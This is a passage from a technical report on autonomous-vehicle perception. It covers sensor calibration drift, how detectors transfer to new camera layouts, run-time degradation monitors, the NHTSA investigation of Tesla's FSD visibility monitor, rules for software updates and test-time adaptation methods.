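(X, Y, Z) = R·p + t

X is the distance to the right of the camera, Y the distance below it and Z the distance ahead. Dividing by Z then gives the column u and row v of the pixel, apart from lens distortion:

u = f·X/Z + u₀ and v = f·Y/Z + v₀

For distant objects, a small rotation of the camera causes much larger errors than a small displacement. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels has turned by 1° since its calibration, everything near the middle of the image shifts by about 17 pixels. A pedestrian half a metre wide covers only 10 pixels at 50 m, so the lidar points from that pedestrian are now projected onto the background in the image. If the camera has instead slid sideways by 10 cm, objects shift by 5 pixels at 20 m and 2 pixels at 50 m.

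### How calibration changes

Most systems measure the extrinsic calibration once and then treat it as constant. In *Auditing Targetless Camera–LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use*, Ma and Yan (2026) name vibration, repeated heating and cooling, and loose mounting tolerances as causes of gradual drift. *MambaFusion* (2026) cites studies that found drifts of 0.5 to 2° in deployed systems. A knock or a repair can change the calibration suddenly, for example when a workshop replaces a windscreen and refits the camera behind it.

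A new vehicle model changes the whole camera layout at once. The cameras may sit higher, cover a wider angle and record more frames per second, and there may be five of them instead of six. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) notes that mounting positions and hardware vary between vehicles even within one fleet. A workshop can measure the new layout to within millimetres, but this doesn't change what the network learned from the old one.

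### How far an error moves an object

The simplest case is a yaw error, in which the sensor has turned to the left or right. At a distance of 50 m, a 1° error moves a point sideways by 50 × sin 1°, or 0.87 m. At 100 m, it moves the point 1.7 m, about half the width of a motorway lane. *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) points out that such errors can make a car ahead appear to be in the neighbouring lane. They can also make a car in the neighbouring lane appear to be directly ahead, so the vehicle may brake for no reason.

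Pitch errors are worse for a camera that estimates distance from the road surface. A camera at height h sees a point on flat ground at an angle θ below the horizon, and the distance to the point is h / tan θ. For a camera 1.5 m above the ground and a point 50 m away, θ is 1.72°. If the camera has tilted by 0.2°, the software uses 1.92° or 1.52°, depending on the direction of the tilt, and gets 45 m or 57 m. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the same tilt shifts a point at 10 m by about 0.24 m. Real detectors also use the apparent size of objects, which makes them less sensitive to tilt than this calculation suggests. A lidar measures range directly, so tilting it raises or lowers the points but hardly changes their distance.

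The position error caused by a timing error grows with an object's speed relative to the car. If the software treats a lidar sweep as 100 ms newer than it is, an object moving at a relative speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h) appears 1.5 m from its true position. Ma and Yan note that a fixed spatial correction can't remove this error, because a parked car and an oncoming one need different shifts.

The nuScenes score averages over four matching distances, so these errors lower it by very different amounts. The table gives the best average precision an otherwise perfect detector could reach if every object had the error shown.

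| Error | Displacement | Matching distances missed | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° yaw, object at 50 m | 0.87 m | 0.5 m | 0.75 |
| 100 ms delay, relative speed 15 m/s | 1.5 m | 0.5 and 1 m | 0.50 |
| 0.2° camera pitch, object at 50 m | 5 to 7 m | 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m | 0 |

Lidar sweeps are hard to match to camera frames by time stamp because a spinning lidar scans different directions at different moments. *CATS-V2V* (2025), a dataset recorded with real vehicles, compares ways of pairing the two. Pairing by time stamp alone gave an average overlap of 0.37 between projected and true object outlines. Calculating when the lidar hit each object and choosing the camera frame nearest that time raised the average to 0.46. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* reports that a lidar delay of a single frame cut detection mAP by up to 88.5%.

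A calibration error shifts all objects by the same rule, so a few measurements can be enough to identify it. Suppose a person corrects two boxes, moving a cyclist 20 m away to the left by 0.35 m and another 40 m away to the left by 0.70 m. Both corrections imply a yaw error of 1°, and changing one stored angle would fix every other box too. Fine-tuning the detector on the same corrections would be a mistake, because the weights would then compensate for the turned sensor and the boxes would be wrong again once a workshop straightened it.

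### Fusion with a misaligned sensor

The effect of a mismatch between camera and lidar depends on which sensor moved. Tahiraj and colleagues tested four fusion detectors with a yaw error in the lidar, then with the opposite error in the camera. The mismatch was identical, but accuracy fell substantially only when the lidar was turned, because these detectors take object positions mainly from lidar points. Most recalibration methods measure only the mismatch and adjust the lidar to fit the camera. If the camera moved, this adjustment makes a correct lidar calibration wrong.

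FlowCalib uses the apparent motion of fixed objects to detect whether a lidar has turned. When a car drives straight ahead, a lamp post should move straight backwards relative to it. If the lidar has turned, the post also seems to drift sideways. In tests with artificial errors of 0.5 to 5°, the method classified 81% of samples correctly, but it raised a false alarm on 26% of the well-aligned ones. It caught only 25% of errors in pitch alone, which shift the whole scene up or down evenly. The researchers removed moving objects using the dataset's labels, which a car on the road doesn't have.

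A detector that combines lidar with a misaligned camera can be less accurate than one that uses lidar alone. *GraphBEV++* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2026) simulated errors in the projection between lidar and camera on nuScenes. BEVFusion, a widely used detector that combines the two sensors, fell from 68.5 to 60.8 mAP, while TransFusion-L, which uses only lidar, scores 65.1.

The score of Song and colleagues' detector fell only from 70.7 to 69.3. For each lidar point projected into the image, the detector also considers the depths of neighbouring points, so a pixel that is slightly off can still receive the right depth. A later stage learns offsets that line up the camera's map of the scene with the lidar's. A version for radar and camera lost 0.9 points under misalignment, compared with 5.0 for an earlier detector. For cameras alone, *NCGR* (2026) reports that a trained correction improved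 robustness over two established detectors without a notable loss under correct calibration. All these methods need training in advance. Adding random misalignment to the training data is easier, but when Song and colleagues tried this on two complete driving systems, they performed noticeably worse on correctly calibrated data.

Real calibration errors may reduce accuracy more than simulated ones. *Geometry-Aware Fisheye-LiDAR Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection in Low-Overlap Setups* (2026) describes tests on recordings from a vehicle with fisheye cameras and imperfect calibration. On a score that combines mAP with errors in position, size and orientation, BEVFusion reached 0.573 and the lidar-only detector 0.742. BEVFusion's orientation estimates were effectively random. On simulated fisheye data the two detectors scored 0.900 and 0.916, so the lenses alone probably don't explain the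 failure, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

### Recalibration on the road

A car could in principle correct its calibration while driving by finding the rotation and translation that best align its sensors' data. Ma and Yan tested a classical version that matches edges in the image with jumps in lidar depth. The method increased a mild rotation error, averaging 1.25°, to 6.24°. Trees, shadows and road texture produce many image edges that don't correspond to jumps in depth. In a diagnostic sample, the true calibration scored better than the starting one in 77% of mild cases, but in 93% the search found a wrong calibration that scored better than the true one.

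Using 20 frames together improved the rotation by 2.5° when errors were large, but it worsened the position by 18 cm. Among mild errors, the method's confidence score did no better than chance at separating good corrections from bad ones. It seemed to work across mild and severe errors together because it was higher for severe errors, where corrections did less harm. Ma and Yan's final safeguard rejected every proposed correction, which left the car with its original calibration.

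In *CalibSwitch*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) trained one network to estimate the calibration and another to decide when to adopt the estimate. A frozen BEVFusion detector then used the adopted calibration. The researchers simulated a lasting change in calibration in two-thirds of the test sequences, with rotations of up to 15° about each axis. Keeping the first estimate throughout gave 62.42 mAP. Adopting a new estimate at every frame gave 64.61, although 49% of those updates made the calibration worse. The selective system adopted fewer than 10% of the estimates, of which only 0.5% were harmful, and reached 66.04.

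The estimates were wrong by 5.9° and 25 cm on average, several times the drift that *MambaFusion* cites. In a separate test without a change during the drive, the detector scored 68.35 with the true calibration, 68.14 with the vehicle's nominal design values and 66.14 with the estimates. A car with ordinary drift would therefore probably do better to keep its factory calibration. The detector tolerates these errors because the lidar still locates the objects, in line with what Tahiraj and colleagues found. Even with a calibration that ignored which way each camera faced, it scored 61.84, just below the 62.20 it reached with lidar alone.

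Zhang and colleagues also tested the system on two real vehicles. For the road vehicle, they first adapted the estimator to 1,582 frames from that vehicle. The average rotation error was then 3.8° with selective updating, compared with 4.9° when the system kept its first estimate. Detections were also more consistent from one frame to the next, but that doesn't show they were more accurate, because a detector can miss the same cyclist in every frame.

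### New layouts and new platforms

Researchers studying sensor placement first asked where to mount the sensors. *Investigating the Impact of Multi-LiDAR Placement on Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found differences of up to 10% in average precision between lidar placements in simulation. *Is Your LiDAR Placement Optimized for 3D Scene Understanding?* (2024) introduced Place3D, a simulated dataset with many placements. The organizers of the RoboSense 2025 challenge, a robot-perception contest with 143 teams, used Place3D to test whether a detector trained on some placements works on others.

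In one team's results, the baseline, a lidar-only version of BEVFusion, scored 87.9 mAP when the lidar placement stayed fixed and 63.0 when it varied. The team raised these scores to 90.4 and 74.6 by training on a mixture of placements, merging several successive lidar sweeps into a denser point cloud, and averaging predictions over flipped copies of the input. On the official test, the baseline scored 0.605 and the winning team scored 0.784, about 30% higher.

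Detectors normally receive each point's coordinates relative to the vehicle and can learn shortcuts from them, such as relying on car roofs being at a certain height. The winning system instead summarizes each small neighbourhood of points by its mean and spread, which encourages the network to learn the shape of objects. Beyond 30 m, where points are sparse, it switches to an ordinary detector.

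The third-placed team reported that merging sweeps raised its score from 0.605 to 0.729, and that mixing placements in training then added only 0.014. Much of the loss under a new placement may therefore come from objects receiving too few points. But mixing placements might have added more without the merged sweeps.

Another track of the contest moved detectors from cars to a drone and then to a four-legged robot, and teams had labels only for the car data. The winner scored 58.54 on the robot, but its exact gain over the baseline is uncertain. Kong and colleagues list the baseline's score as 45.07, but its scores for cars and pedestrians average 47.07, and elsewhere they give it a much lower score for cars.

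The winning team pretrained its detector on six driving datasets. The team also estimated the ground plane in each point cloud and rotated the cloud to make the ground level, which requires no labels or training. This levelling added 5.1 points, while fine-tuning on the contest's data added 3.0. Another team randomly tilted the data recorded from cars during training to imitate a moving robot, which raised its score for cars by 14.5 points. Training on pseudo-labels for the new platform's recordings then added another 11.0 points.

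In the contest's description, generalization "without retraining" means only that teams didn't fine-tune for each placement. All the winning methods involved training a detector.

### Released-to-Real

The strongest evidence that a detector can move to a new vehicle with its weights unchanged comes from *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Toyota's North American research division and the University of North Texas. Using a method they call Released-to-Real, the researchers ran publicly released camera detectors trained on nuScenes on the camera systems of three vehicles, which had one, four and five cameras. The new cameras sat 0.2 to 0.3 m higher than those of nuScenes, and most had a wider field of view. They recorded ten frames per second, whereas the detectors had been trained on two frames per second.

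The table shows results on the five-camera system for StreamPETR, a detector that carries information about objects from one frame to the next. Each row includes the corrections from the rows above it.

| Step | What it adjusts | Vehicle mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calibration of the new cameras | Nothing in the images or the network | 0.041 |
| Re-rendering | Lens and image geometry | 0.200 |
| Spatial correction | Camera height | 0.207 |
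| Temporal correction | Interval between memory updates | 0.420 |

The detector scored 0.041 even though it had the right calibration for every camera, so recalibrating the sensors would not have helped. The error came from associations the network had learned from the old cameras, such as how large a car looks at a given distance.

Re-rendering resamples each image to look as if the nuScenes camera in the corresponding position had taken it. At the same image width, a camera covering 88° shows objects about 1.4 times smaller than one covering 70°, so a car 30 m away looks as large as a car at 41 m did in training. Resampling restores the size objects had in training, but it discards the edges of the new image if the old camera had a narrower view.

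To find what else the network had retained, the researchers fed it images without recognizable content, including noise and photographs with a scrambled layout. Some internal signals stayed the same whatever the image contained and depended mainly on the pixel's row. This makes sense on a flat road, where the row at which an object touches the ground indicates its distance. But the relation depends on the camera's height. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.75 m high, a point on the road 50 m away appears about 35 rows below the horizon. If the camera is 1.5 m high, a point on that same row is about 43 m away.

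The spatial correction subtracts this fixed pattern P_s from the network's internal features F and adds one suited to the new camera:

F_new = F − P_s + P_t

Here P_t is the old pattern with the rows below the horizon stretched according to the ratio of the camera heights. On the one-camera vehicle, predicted distances to vehicles within 10 m rose from 92% to 95% of the true values, and vehicle mAP rose from 0.211 to 0.243. The gain on the five-camera system was much smaller.

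The temporal correction concerns StreamPETR's memory, which received an entry every half second during training. At ten frames per second, the memory fills five times as fast and covers only a fifth of the time, so it holds much less of each object's motion. The researchers ran five copies of the memory, started a tenth of a second apart and each updated every half second. This kept the spacing used in training while letting the detector produce boxes for every frame. The correction doubled the score on the five-camera system, though the gain might have been smaller if the researchers had applied it before correcting the images' geometry.

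Nobody labelled objects, answered questions or judged outputs to make these corrections. For the public detectors, every setting followed from the known calibrations and frame rates of the old and new cameras. The project also tunes a planner on recordings of human driving, using a separate method. The scores warrant some caution because the reference boxes came from a lidar detector and tracker, and a vision-language model reviewed the tracks instead of human annotators.

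Another detector, Sparse4D v3, started with a much higher score on the one-camera vehicle, 0.392 before any correction, and reached 0.467 after all of them. It uses the calibration directly, by projecting candidate objects into the images and reading the features there. The benefit of a correct calibration alone therefore depends heavily on how the network uses it.

Zhu and colleagues also moved detectors from nuScenes to two other public datasets, Waymo and Lyft. They compared the results with those of CoIn3D, a 2026 method that retrains the detector to cope with different camera layouts, and those of a detector trained on the target dataset. Each cell gives the mAP for cars on Waymo, then on Lyft.

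| Detector | Unchanged | Corrected, weights frozen | Retrained with CoIn3D | Trained on the target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDepth | 0.040 / 0.112 | – | 0.381 / 0.375 | 0.552 / 0.602 |
| BEVFormer | 0.054 / 0.149 | 0.168 / 0.270 | 0.249 / 0.237 | – |
| PETR (single frame) | 0.048 / 0.013 | 0.164 / 0.310 | 0.200 / 0.332 | – |
| StreamPETR | 0.070 / 0.065 | 0.232 / 0.358 | – | – |
| Sparse4D v3 | 0.171 / 0.143 | 0.346 / 0.500 | – | – |

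PETR and BEVFormer are the only detectors of their type that were tested with both the corrections and retraining on Waymo and Lyft. For PETR, the corrections came close to retraining on mAP but did not match it. On the combined score that Zhu and colleagues emphasize, the corrected PETR was slightly ahead, 0.317 to 0.309 on Waymo and 0.474 to 0.456 on Lyft, mainly because it estimated the cars' orientation better. The retrained version found and located more cars. For BEVFormer, retraining did better than the corrections on Waymo but worse on Lyft.

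The corrected Sparse4D v3 beat every retrained detector on Lyft and came within about 0.10 of the detector trained on Lyft data. On Waymo the gap was 0.21. Waymo's cameras sit 0.75 m higher than nuScenes's, while Lyft's layout is fairly similar, and most of the gain there came from moving the principal point to the familiar image row. These gaps don't measure how much target data would improve Sparse4D v3, because the reference trained on target data is a different detector.

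Better detection also improved simulated driving. With a rule-based planner, correcting StreamPETR raised the share of events without a failure from 71.4% to 79.9% and reduced at-fault collisions from 25.8% to 15.2%. With perfect detections, the planner succeeded in 89.7% of events. For Sparse4D v3, which started out much better, success rose only from 79.9% to 80.5%.

The researchers also applied the corrections to a version of StreamPETR in Autoware, an open-source driving system. Its vehicle score on the five-camera recordings rose from 0.204 to 0.477. The model's developers haven't published the calibration of the cameras they trained it on, so Zhu and colleagues had to choose the row-stretching factor on the one-camera vehicle and reuse it. Pedestrian detection stayed weak, at 0.231, on a test set with only 293 pedestrian boxes. Engineers who wanted to apply the method to another kind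 of detector would have to find where that network stores its assumptions about the old cameras. Zhu and colleagues have not yet automated that step.

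## How operators handle degraded perception now

Companies that run automated vehicles monitor the sensors and the perception model, and when a monitor detects a problem, the vehicle slows, stops or returns control to a driver. They also keep vehicles off the road in conditions they haven't validated. They rarely change the model in response to a particular fog bank or a low sun. Instead, they record the difficult conditions, retrain the model, test it and send the new version to the fleet, often months later. A method that adapts models from human feedback is worth using only if it shortens that wait or lets vehicles run safely where they now can't.

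### How run-time monitors work, and what they miss

A sensor-health monitor screens the data before the perception model uses it. It can check whether frames arrive on time, how sharp the image is, how many pixels are saturated and how many laser pulses return from the road just ahead. Mud on a lens is fairly easy to recognize because one patch of the image stays blurred while the scene moves. Thin fog is harder to recognize because every pixel works and the nearby kerb still looks sharp, even though a cyclist 80 m away may have faded into the background.

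An uncertainty monitor uses the model's own outputs. If a detector gives a box the class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Class probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give an entropy of 0.10, and two equal probabilities give 0.69, the maximum for two classes. Another approach is to run several networks and measure how much their outputs differ. But networks trained on the same clear-weather recordings tend to make the same mistakes, so they can all wrongly report that a foggy road is empty. Entropy also can't reveal objects that the detector draws no box around, such as the pedestrians missed at night in the tests by Mahin and colleagues.

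An unusual-input monitor compares each frame with the training data. It summarizes the frame as a list of numbers z, taken from inside the network, and calculates how far z lies from the training average μ:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance of the training frames, so D measures distance in units of their normal variation. Engineers might set the alarm at a value that only 1% of training frames exceed. But the model may still be right about an unfamiliar frame. In the snow recordings of Yang and Bos, lidar detectors found cars more accurately as the snowfall grew heavier, so a monitor of this kind might have raised more alarms as the detectors improved. Missing a real failure is more dangerous. If the model overlooks a pedestrian on a familiar street, the monitor may not raise an alarm, because one pedestrian hardly changes a summary of the whole frame.

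Comparing two kinds of sensor can catch some of these misses. If radar detects a large object 60 m ahead and the camera detector reports an empty lane, at least one of them is wrong. This check requires a second sensor that the weather affects differently, which camera-only cars lack.

The alarm threshold matters as much as the choice of monitor. Suppose a vehicle drives for 10,000 minutes, of which 100 have degraded visibility. A monitor that catches 90% of the degraded minutes and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others produces 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones. Drivers learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong, and a car that brakes at every false alarm is dangerous. Raising the threshold might cut the false alarms to 20 but leave 40 degraded minutes undetected instead of 10.

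The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated Tesla for unnecessary braking and missing warnings. In 2022 it opened an evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 cars, which it closed on 2 July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). The same day, NHTSA asked Tesla how it had reduced false braking in poor visibility and whether the changes had caused the system to miss more real hazards (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

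### Slowing down and handing over

A timely alarm still leaves the vehicle to get through the fog. To stop before a stationary obstacle, it needs a distance of

v·T + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, T the delay before braking and a the deceleration. Take fog in which the cameras can detect a stopped car at 60 m, and a deceleration of 6 m/s². An automated system that reacts in half a second can drive at up to 86 km/h. An attentive driver who needs 1.5 seconds has to stay below about 70 km/h. A driver who has to look up, understand the situation and take over might need five seconds, which limits the safe speed to 37 km/h.

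Handing control to the driver works only if the warning comes well before the hazard, or if the car has already slowed down. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it has to slow down and find a place to stop. A stationary car in fog is also a hazard to the traffic behind it.

In its request, NHTSA asks how long Tesla's system takes to recognize an obscured view, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged and to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. A fast perception model doesn't help much if most of the delay comes from the later steps.

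### The investigation of Tesla's visibility monitor

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began removing radar from its perception system in mid-2021, it introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating this software. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), which closes the first stage of the investigation, defines the alleged defect as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

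| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | Fatal crash in reduced visibility |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins developing an update to the monitor |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 further questions |
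| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA extends the deadline for eight of them to 23 September |

TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026) reports that the number of crashes under investigation rose from four to nine between the probe's opening and its upgrade. One crash was fatal, killing a pedestrian. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Full Self-Driving (FSD) failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the collision. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

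If a car that was clearly visible a second ago vanishes without leaving the lane, software could treat the disappearance as a warning sign and slow down. There is no such warning when the detector never found the car, so that failure would need a different remedy.

Tesla concluded that its update to the monitor, had it been installed at the time, "may have affected 3 of the 9" incidents. An earlier warning could affect a crash without preventing it, and the estimate covers only known crashes, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the update adds. In a second document with the same title, which opens the engineering analysis, NHTSA extends its concern to the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated". In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

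The count of nine is also unreliable. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents that may be related. Calculating a crash rate would also require knowing how far the cars drove in fog or glare. A company that can't reliably find its own low-visibility failures will struggle to select the right recordings for retraining, or to show that a retrained model fails less often.

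In its July request, NHTSA asks for data on two versions of the monitor: the size of the training and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the alarm thresholds, and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Finally, it asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime, which matters because a better monitor won't help drivers who overlook the quieter alert.

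The agency also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which seems to the agency particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The title alone doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers had concluded. Another question asks how Tesla defines "regressions", a term that often appears in the company's records of system performance. In software, a regression is usually something that worked in the old version and fails in the new one.

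Tesla stated in April 2025 that "direct photon counting" had eliminated degradation from glare. The request covers the test results and which cars have this capability. If "direct photon counting" means the network reads raw sensor values, the method may preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it can't recover light beyond a pixel's maximum.

Tesla didn't immediately respond to reporters when the agency upgraded the investigation, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The company has long said that the system can't drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times, as reported in Fortune's *fog dust and sun glare are causing tesla crashes* (2024). This is partly reasonable, since an attentive driver can see fog through the windscreen without an alert. But the driver can't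 see how much the fog has reduced the detector's range, and has no reason to suspect a problem if the car has been following traffic smoothly.

Drivers' expectations also matter. NHTSA notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. The request quotes public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA has separately told Tesla it is concerned about a function that recommends turning on FSD when the driver may be unable to supervise continuously.

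The eight questions with the later deadline include those about the crashes, the updates, photon counting and "Radar Saves Us". Tesla said it needed the extra time to find and compile the material, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The investigation was still open in early October. The agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, but the analysis doesn't always lead to one.

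### Waymo in snow and Tesla at night

An operator can avoid relying on a monitor in the worst conditions by not driving in them. Engineers call the permitted roads, weather, hours and speeds the operational design domain. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes four steps for extending this domain to winter weather. The company first studied the conditions by driving tens of thousands of miles in snow in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. It then designed hardware and software for them, including heated sensors that clean themselves and a model that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road. The third step is testing on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. The fourth is opening the service with rules about when vehicles may operate in local conditions.

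Some adjustments happen while the car is driving. When it detects low traction, it slows down and then brakes and accelerates more gently. Each car also collects weather data and shares it with the rest of the fleet in the city. In principle, neither response requires new model weights.

Waymo gives no detection scores in snow and no thresholds at which it suspends service, so outsiders can judge the method but not its results. Waymo and Tesla had vehicles in Detroit by 10 November 2026, when WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) described the winter as a test still to come.

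Tesla limits the hours its robotaxis operate in Austin. Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that the service launched in June 2025 with hours from 6 a.m. to midnight, and that Tesla later moved closing time to 10 p.m. On 3 October 2026, Musk announced an extension to 11 p.m. He wrote that the remaining obstacle was to avoid running over pets that are hard to see at night, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac. He also maintained that cameras can see very well in the dark when the AI counts photons.

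A closing time is easy to enforce and needs no monitor, but it is a crude way to limit driving in the dark. The sun sets in Austin soon after seven in early October, so closing at 11 p.m. still leaves the robotaxis driving for almost four hours after sunset. This reduces night-time trips but does not remove the hazard Musk described. A limit based on measured light, street lighting and speed would match the hazard better, but Tesla would need evidence of how well its detector works at each light level.

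### Why a better model can invalidate old test results

Engineers usually compare a retrained perception model with the old one on the same recordings. This comparison can mislead because the recordings come from drives that the old model influenced. A new model changes the planner's decisions, which change the vehicle's position and speed, and therefore what its sensors record next. Researchers call the resulting difference in the data a closed-loop shift. It can occur even if the weather, roads and other drivers stay the same.

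A car's detector might often mistake spray behind lorries for solid objects, so the car keeps well back and only 2% of frames show a lorry at close range. If engineers then train a new detector that makes fewer errors at every distance, the car follows more closely because there are fewer false obstacles, and the share of close-range frames might rise to 15%.

| | Error rate, long range | Error rate, close range | Average on old recordings | Average when driving |
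|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 2% | 12% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| New detector | 1% | 10% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The new detector makes about half as many errors as its predecessor on the old recordings. It makes slightly more on the road than its predecessor did, because the car now spends more time where detection is difficult. Errors at close range also leave less time to brake.

The same effect can void a formal safety guarantee. Suppose engineers have proved that the car won't hit the vehicle ahead as long as the detector's distance error stays below 1 m, and have measured that the error stays below 1 m in 99.9% of frames. The proof may still hold with a new detector, but the 99.9% was measured on frames the car recorded while driving with the old one. The engineers have to measure the rate again while the car drives with the new detector.

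Many developers first run a new model in "shadow mode", in which it processes live data but doesn't control the car. This is safe, but the old model still determines where the car goes, so shadow mode can't reveal a closed-loop shift. Simulation can reveal one, to the extent that the simulated spray and traffic behave like real spray and traffic. Developers then release the model to a few closely supervised vehicles, which can return to the old version if needed, to test how it drives on the road.

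### What the rules require when a model changes

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. No federal agency approves a perception model before its release, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can act afterwards. If a manufacturer determines that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA and the owners and provide a free remedy, even if the remedy is a software update that owners never notice. NHTSA therefore asks Tesla whether it intends to file a recall for each update related to the alleged defect and, if not, why not. It also asks for the reason for each update, the software versions before and after, a safety assessment, and the expected and actual reduction in crashes.

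The European Union, Japan and many other places require cars to be approved before sale and apply UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates. Manufacturers need an audited process for managing updates and must be able to identify the software that affects each approved system. Before releasing an update, they must assess whether it affects such a system. If it changes what the authority approved, they may need to extend the approval or get a new one. If installing an update while driving might be unsafe, the manufacturer must prevent the car from being driven during installation.

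A car that alters its own weights fits poorly into either system. Its software version no longer identifies the model it is running, because two cars that left the factory with identical weights may differ after a week in different weather. To reconstruct a crash, investigators would need the exact weights at the time, or a complete log of the updates that produced them. A mistaken or malicious correction from a user could also change the car's behaviour before an engineer reviewed it.

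The amount of testing required is an even greater obstacle. To show with 95% confidence that serious perception failures occur less than once per million kilometres, a company needs about three million kilometres without one. Potter puts Waymo's fleet at more than 4,000 driverless vehicles. If 4,000 cars each drove 250 km a day with the same model, they would cover that distance in three days. If fog made up 2% of their driving, they would need 150 days to drive that far in fog. A single car with its own weights would need about 33 years to drive three million kilometres in all weather combined, and it would have to start again each time its weights changed.

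Simulation can reduce these times, but engineers still need to know which model they are testing. A manufacturer could instead limit what the car may change. It might test a dozen adapters in advance and let the car switch between them, or let the car correct a camera's angle by up to 1°. The car could then use feedback from a passenger or a remote operator to choose a configuration that engineers had already tested, though the engineers would also have to test the switching. This would keep the amount of evidence needed manageable, but only for conditions the engineers had anticipated. Other conditions would still require data collection, retraining and a new release.

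## Adapting at run time without human input

A car that enters a fog bank records thousands of unlabelled foggy frames within minutes. Test-time adaptation uses these frames to update the model while the car is driving. This takes no human effort, so human feedback makes sense only where it achieves something test-time adaptation can't. Most methods recompute normalization statistics, train the model to be more confident, or train it on its own predictions, and many combine these steps.

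### New normalization values

Recomputing the normalization values can undo a change in the overall strength of a network's internal signals. Suppose a signal that responds to edges had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in training. In clear weather, a cyclist's outline produces a value of 18, which the network rescales to (18 − 10)/4 = 2. Fog that halves every response reduces the value to 9, which the network rescales to (9 − 10)/4 = −0.25, so the later layers receive a below-average edge signal where the cyclist is. If the system measures the mean and standard deviation again on foggy frames, it gets 5 and 2, and the rescaled value returns to (9 − 5)/2 = 2 without any change to the network's weights.

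Real fog weakens distant objects more than near ones. If a distant cyclist's outline produces only 6, the new values turn it into 0.5, which is better than the −1 from the old values but well short of 2.

### Entropy minimization

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adds a training step that needs no labels. Its loss is the entropy of the model's predictions, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which uncertainty monitors also use. For each batch of frames, Tent recomputes the normalization values and makes its predictions. To reduce the entropy, it then uses the gradient of the batch's entropy to adjust each layer's scales γ and shifts β, which turn a normalized signal x̄ into γx̄ + β. Tent changes only these scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. The new values take effect with the next batch.

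On small photographs with severe artificial damage, the unadapted model misclassified 40.8% of the images. New normalization values alone cut the error to 17.3%, and Tent cut it to 14.3%. The new normalization values therefore accounted for almost nine-tenths of Tent's improvement.

Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions are more often right. But the loss contains no information about whether a particular prediction is right. Suppose the model looks at a pedestrian and gives a probability of 0.6 to "signpost" and 0.4 to "pedestrian". If p is the probability of "signpost" and z = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the score behind it, the slope of the loss is

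dL/dz = −z·p(1 − p)

At p = 0.6, z is 0.405 and the slope is −0.097. Training moves z against the slope, so with a step size of 1, z rises to 0.503 and p to 0.62. After ten such steps, the model assigns a 90% probability to the pedestrian being a signpost. With a correct label, the slope of the usual training loss would be 0.6, so one step with the same step size would move z further and in the opposite direction, lowering p to 0.45.

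Tent can still correct some errors because all predictions share the same scales and shifts. Suppose the batch also contains three pedestrians that the model recognizes with a probability of 0.8 each, and that the update can only raise or lower all four pedestrian scores together. The three correct predictions contribute a combined 0.665 toward raising the scores, compared with 0.097 toward lowering them from the wrong one. One step raises the misread pedestrian's predicted probability of being a pedestrian from 0.4 to 0.54.

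When most predictions in a batch are wrong, the same mechanism spreads the errors. This may have happened when Wang and colleagues moved a classifier from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. The classifier misread 71.3% of the house numbers before adaptation and 79.8% afterwards.

### A teacher and a student

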